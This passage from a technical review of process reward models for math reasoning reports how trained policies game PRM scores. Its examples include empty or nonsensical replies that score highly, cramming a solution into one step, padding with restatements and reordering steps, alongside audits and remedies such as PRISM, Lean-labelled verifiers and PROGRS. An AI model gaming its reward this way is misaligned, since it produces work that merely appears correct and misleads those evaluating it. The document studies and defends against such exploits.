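| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style and the rest to content. But the remaining gain need not reflect better reasoning, because rewording would also preserve an elaborate but wrong argument.

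The drop of 0.169 is also much larger than the 0.02 by which rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions, although that test used the larger Skywork PRM. Evidently, a PRM's scores can seem unaffected by style on ordinary text and still depend on style in ways that a policy learns to exploit in training. The researchers also searched directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions, which worked well against the smallest PRM and poorly against the larger two.

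*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports similar behaviour. A policy trained with an ordinary supervised PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. With a different PRM, the policy instead put its whole solution into one long step, which gives the PRM only one chance to find a mistake.

### Padding, reordering and confident words

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five PRMs using only edits that should leave the score unchanged. They had a Llama model write solutions to 1,000 problems and insert a plausible mistake into half of them. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained. A short example shows the three edits:

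- **Original**: First, a = 2 · 3 = 6. Independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4. Then a + b = 10.
- **Padding**: adds steps such as "To summarise: both a and b are computed."
- **Reordering**: puts the calculation of b before that of a.
- **Confident words**: "Clearly, a = 2 · 3 = 6."

Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions. The reasoning was still valid in 96% of the padded solutions, 99% of those with confident words and 89% of the reordered ones. The researchers removed the edits that had failed.

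They measured the inflation rate, which is the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%, and lost correlation, which is the correlation between score and correctness before the edit minus the correlation after it. A PRM can do badly on one measure and well on the other. For example, if an edit raised every score by the same amount, the scores would be inflated but their correlation with correctness would stay the same.

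| PRM | Correlation before edits | Lost to padding | Lost to reordering | Inflated by padding | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

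Confident words had the least effect, lowering correlation by at most 0.020, but they still inflated 13.9% of the Qwen PRM's scores. The RLHFlow PRM looks robust mainly because its scores were only weakly related to correctness to begin with.

The researchers scored every solution by the mean of its step scores, which explains how padding can raise a score. Suppose a solution has k steps with mean score r, and someone adds m restatements with mean score q. If the original steps keep their scores, then

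new mean = (kr + mq) / (k + m)

change = new mean − r = m(q − r) / (k + m)

Since m and k are positive, the score rises only if q is greater than r, that is, if the restatements score above the solution's existing mean. Padding therefore raises the scores of flawed solutions most. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.50, and adding four restatements at 0.9 raises it to 0.70. If every original step had scored 0.95, the same restatements would lower the mean to 0.925.

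The inflation rate also reflects flawed solutions more than good ones. If scores can't exceed 1, a solution that starts above 0.91 can't gain more than 10%, so it can't count as inflated.

Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 under padding, which suggests that the added restatements scored slightly below the existing means. Its correlation still fell because the effect varied between solutions. In a control test with neutral filler, the correlation fell by only 0.012.

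A PRM can be sensitive to reordering even when its scores are accurate. Math-Shepherd estimates the chance of success after each step, and that chance can depend on the order of the steps even when the final state does not. Suppose a solver's chance of success is 0.8 after step A alone, 0.4 after step B alone, and 0.8 after both. Perfectly accurate scores would average 0.8 for the order A, B (0.8, then 0.8) and 0.6 for the order B, A (0.4, then 0.8). The last score would be 0.8 either way, so some of the instability comes from averaging scores that predict success.

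Shihab and colleagues tried three simple ways to detect the edits. The best one used the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and a language model's verdict. It caught 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5–6% of ordinary solutions.

### How aggregation changes the effect of an edit

The audits' results on padding seem to conflict. Tiwari and colleagues found that extra words changed the Qwen PRM's score by only −0.01 on average, while Shihab and colleagues found that extra steps inflated nearly half of its scores.

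Aggregation probably explains much of the difference. Tiwari's team used the lowest step score, which an extra step can't raise unless it changes how the PRM scores the other steps. The Qwen team had recommended the minimum or product for PRMs trained to find errors, so the 47.6% figure applies to a scoring rule that the PRM's developers did not recommend. But the edits also differed, because the wordier versions in the first audit lengthened existing steps, while the second audit added new ones. Rescoring the padded solutions from *EST-PRM* with the minimum rule would separate the two explanations.

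The table shows how padding and deletion affect each rule's result. It uses the flawed solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and assumes that the remaining steps keep their scores.

| Rule | Original | Four restatements at 0.9 added | One step at 0.9 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Product | 0.0081 | 0.0053 | 0.0090 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

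The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores. It removes the product's bias against long solutions but, like the ordinary mean, can reward padding. Removing a sound step raises the product. Neither padding nor removing a sound step changes the minimum here, but it gives full marks to a near-empty reply with no errors.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how deleting a step affects best-of-32 selection. For each problem, Zheng deleted a step that the written argument needed from one solution, left the answer unchanged, and put the edited version back among the candidates. Zheng then applied different aggregation rules to the same PRM scores. Across seven PRMs and two benchmarks, the selected solution changed an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference was positive in all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark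 and statistically significant in 11.

For the Qwen PRM, the differences were only 1.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH-500, and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance. The product and the geometric mean were also about equally accurate on unedited solutions. Both selected right answers to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. Yet they selected different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems, so rules with similar answer accuracy can still differ greatly in which reasoning they select. Zheng cautions that a different selection isn't necessarily worse.

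### Training against plausible mistakes

No aggregation rule can help much if the PRM gives wrong steps high scores. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps, the Qwen PRM accepted 96% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to training data such as PRM800K, in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones.

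They argue that accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting correct work. Suppose a scorer gives whole solutions a yes or no, a share p of the solutions is right, the scorer accepts a share α of the wrong ones, and it rejects a share β of the right ones. With enough samples, best-of-N selection picks a right solution with probability

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

If α is zero, this limit is 1 for any β (unless the scorer rejects everything), so rejecting correct work only increases the number of samples needed. If α is above zero, the probability stays below 1 however many samples are drawn. Agrawal and colleagues set one error rate to zero to analyse the other, but when α is above zero, raising β also lowers the limit, so rejecting correct work isn't harmless.

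Their training method, PRISM, compares two possible next steps after the same partial solution. The loss is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores as high as the correct one. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers created more by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step, which brought the total to about 220,000. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplification hasn't happened yet.

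PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. If whole solutions had the same error rates and 20% of them were right, the formula's limit for the share of correct selections would rise from 26% to 32%, so most selections would still be wrong. The artificial pairs could also teach a PRM to reject valid shortcuts, since a later step may be true and easy to derive.

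PRISM's gains in policy training varied by benchmark. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 42.5% on GSM8K when trained with PRISM and 31.2% when trained with the original Qwen PRM. On MATH-500 it scored 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with the Qwen PRM. On OlympiadBench it scored slightly lower with PRISM, at 4.0% compared with 5.0%. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on answer rewards.

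A plausible wrong step is more useful for training if the researcher knows exactly why it is wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of formal logic that a program has verified. They change one step, for example by applying a rule in the wrong direction, and check that the new step breaks the rules or doesn't follow from the earlier ones. They then recalculate the later steps as if the false conclusion were true, so that no later contradiction reveals the error. Finally, they translate both chains, which are identical up to the error, into ordinary language.

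The resulting PRMs were tested on seven reasoning benchmarks by having them choose the best of eight solutions. The Llama PRM averaged 59.1% and the Qwen PRM 61.5%, compared with 52.8% and 56.7% when the original models chose. The best competing PRMs reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the lead was small. The training transferred only weakly to mathematics, where the Llama PRM's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2. The errors come from a fixed set of templates, which may not cover the mistakes that models make on their own.

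### Step labels from proof checkers

A formal checker can also label mistakes that a model makes naturally. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small models write solutions in formal notation and used the checkers Z3 and Isabelle to label 40,000 steps. PRMs trained on these labels became better at judging steps written in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step outscored a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama PRM and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen PRM.

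This training can also make a PRM too strict, because a formal checker enforces exactness, which is only part of what makes a step acceptable to a mathematician. In one solution, a model looking for a whole number between two limits rounded 245/45 to 5.44. The rounding didn't affect the answer, but the Llama PRM's score for the step fell from 1.00 before training to 0.68 after it.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to proofs written in ordinary language, which have no final answer to check. Claude models wrote each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The models did not receive Lean's output, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. The researchers labelled the steps from Lean's results, using the first-error rule. A second model filtered out failures that came only from the Lean code. This produced about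 152,000 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to label the prose without access to any Lean code. For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K for the same number of updates.

| Test | Before training | PRM800K | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, all steps in a proof labelled correctly | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
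| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| PRMBench, first error found | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same source as the training data, so the other tests are better evidence that the verifier generalises. Training on PRM800K still gave better results on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble the PRM800K data. The researchers also didn't train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

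Lean's verdict is exact for the formal step, but it is a reliable label for the prose step only if the two steps match. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps that Lean had rejected from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 in each class sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this mostly to correct steps whose Lean versions failed for formal reasons. The second model had missed these failures, so the training data still contain sound steps labelled as incorrect.

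The verifier was modestly better at choosing proofs. With 16 candidates per olympiad problem, it chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K version and 32.4% for random choice. The researchers suggest using the verifier as a training reward but haven't tested this, so it is unclear whether a policy could exploit it.

### Keeping the answer dominant

Another remedy is to accept that the PRM makes mistakes and limit the harm they can do. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PROGRS. For each attempt, they combine the PRM's step scores into one process score S and add it to the usual answer advantage:

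- Right answer: Ψ = answer advantage + λS
- Wrong answer: Ψ = answer advantage + λ(S − average S of the wrong attempts)

The weight λ controls the PRM's influence. Centring subtracts the average, so the wrong attempts at a problem receive no bonus as a group, though the PRM can still score some of them higher than others.

In one example, the model has to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive w, x, y and z. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The solution reads well and has a process score of 0.736. Wrong attempts at the same problem average 0.643, so centring reduces this solution's bonus from 0.736λ to 0.093λ.

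Centring the bonus reduces noise but, contrary to the paper's argument, it generally also changes the average update. The average of ∇ log π over all possible attempts is zero, but restricting it to wrong attempts gives the gradient of the probability of a wrong answer. An uncentred bonus therefore pushes the policy towards wrong answers. Centring removes that push, which is a stronger case for the method than the paper makes.

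The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. PROGRS also lowers the process score when the scores of neighbouring steps differ a lot, and the last row shows results without this penalty.

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards, 8 attempts per problem | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| Answer rewards, 16 attempts per problem | 69.7% | 31.5% |
| PROGRS, 8 attempts per problem | 74.9% | 35.6% |
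| PROGRS without centring | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS without the variation penalty | 71.8% | 32.5% |

On MATH-500, using the PRM score without centring it cancelled the benefit of process rewards, but averaged over all six benchmarks, removing the variation penalty lowered accuracy almost as much as removing centring. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to a larger model. On a model with 7 billion parameters, PROGRS raised MATH-500 accuracy from 77.3% to 81.5% compared with the better answer-only run, but lowered AMC 2023 accuracy from 66.0% to 57.0%. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks was 42.1% with PROGRS and 42.6% with answer-only rewards.

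The answer reward also stops dominating when every attempt at a problem fails, because PRM scores alone then determine which attempts training encourages. If a near-empty reply scores 1.0 and the other failed attempts average 0.6, the near-empty reply still gets a positive Ψ. Only the answer rewards on other problems would then discourage the policy from writing more replies like it.
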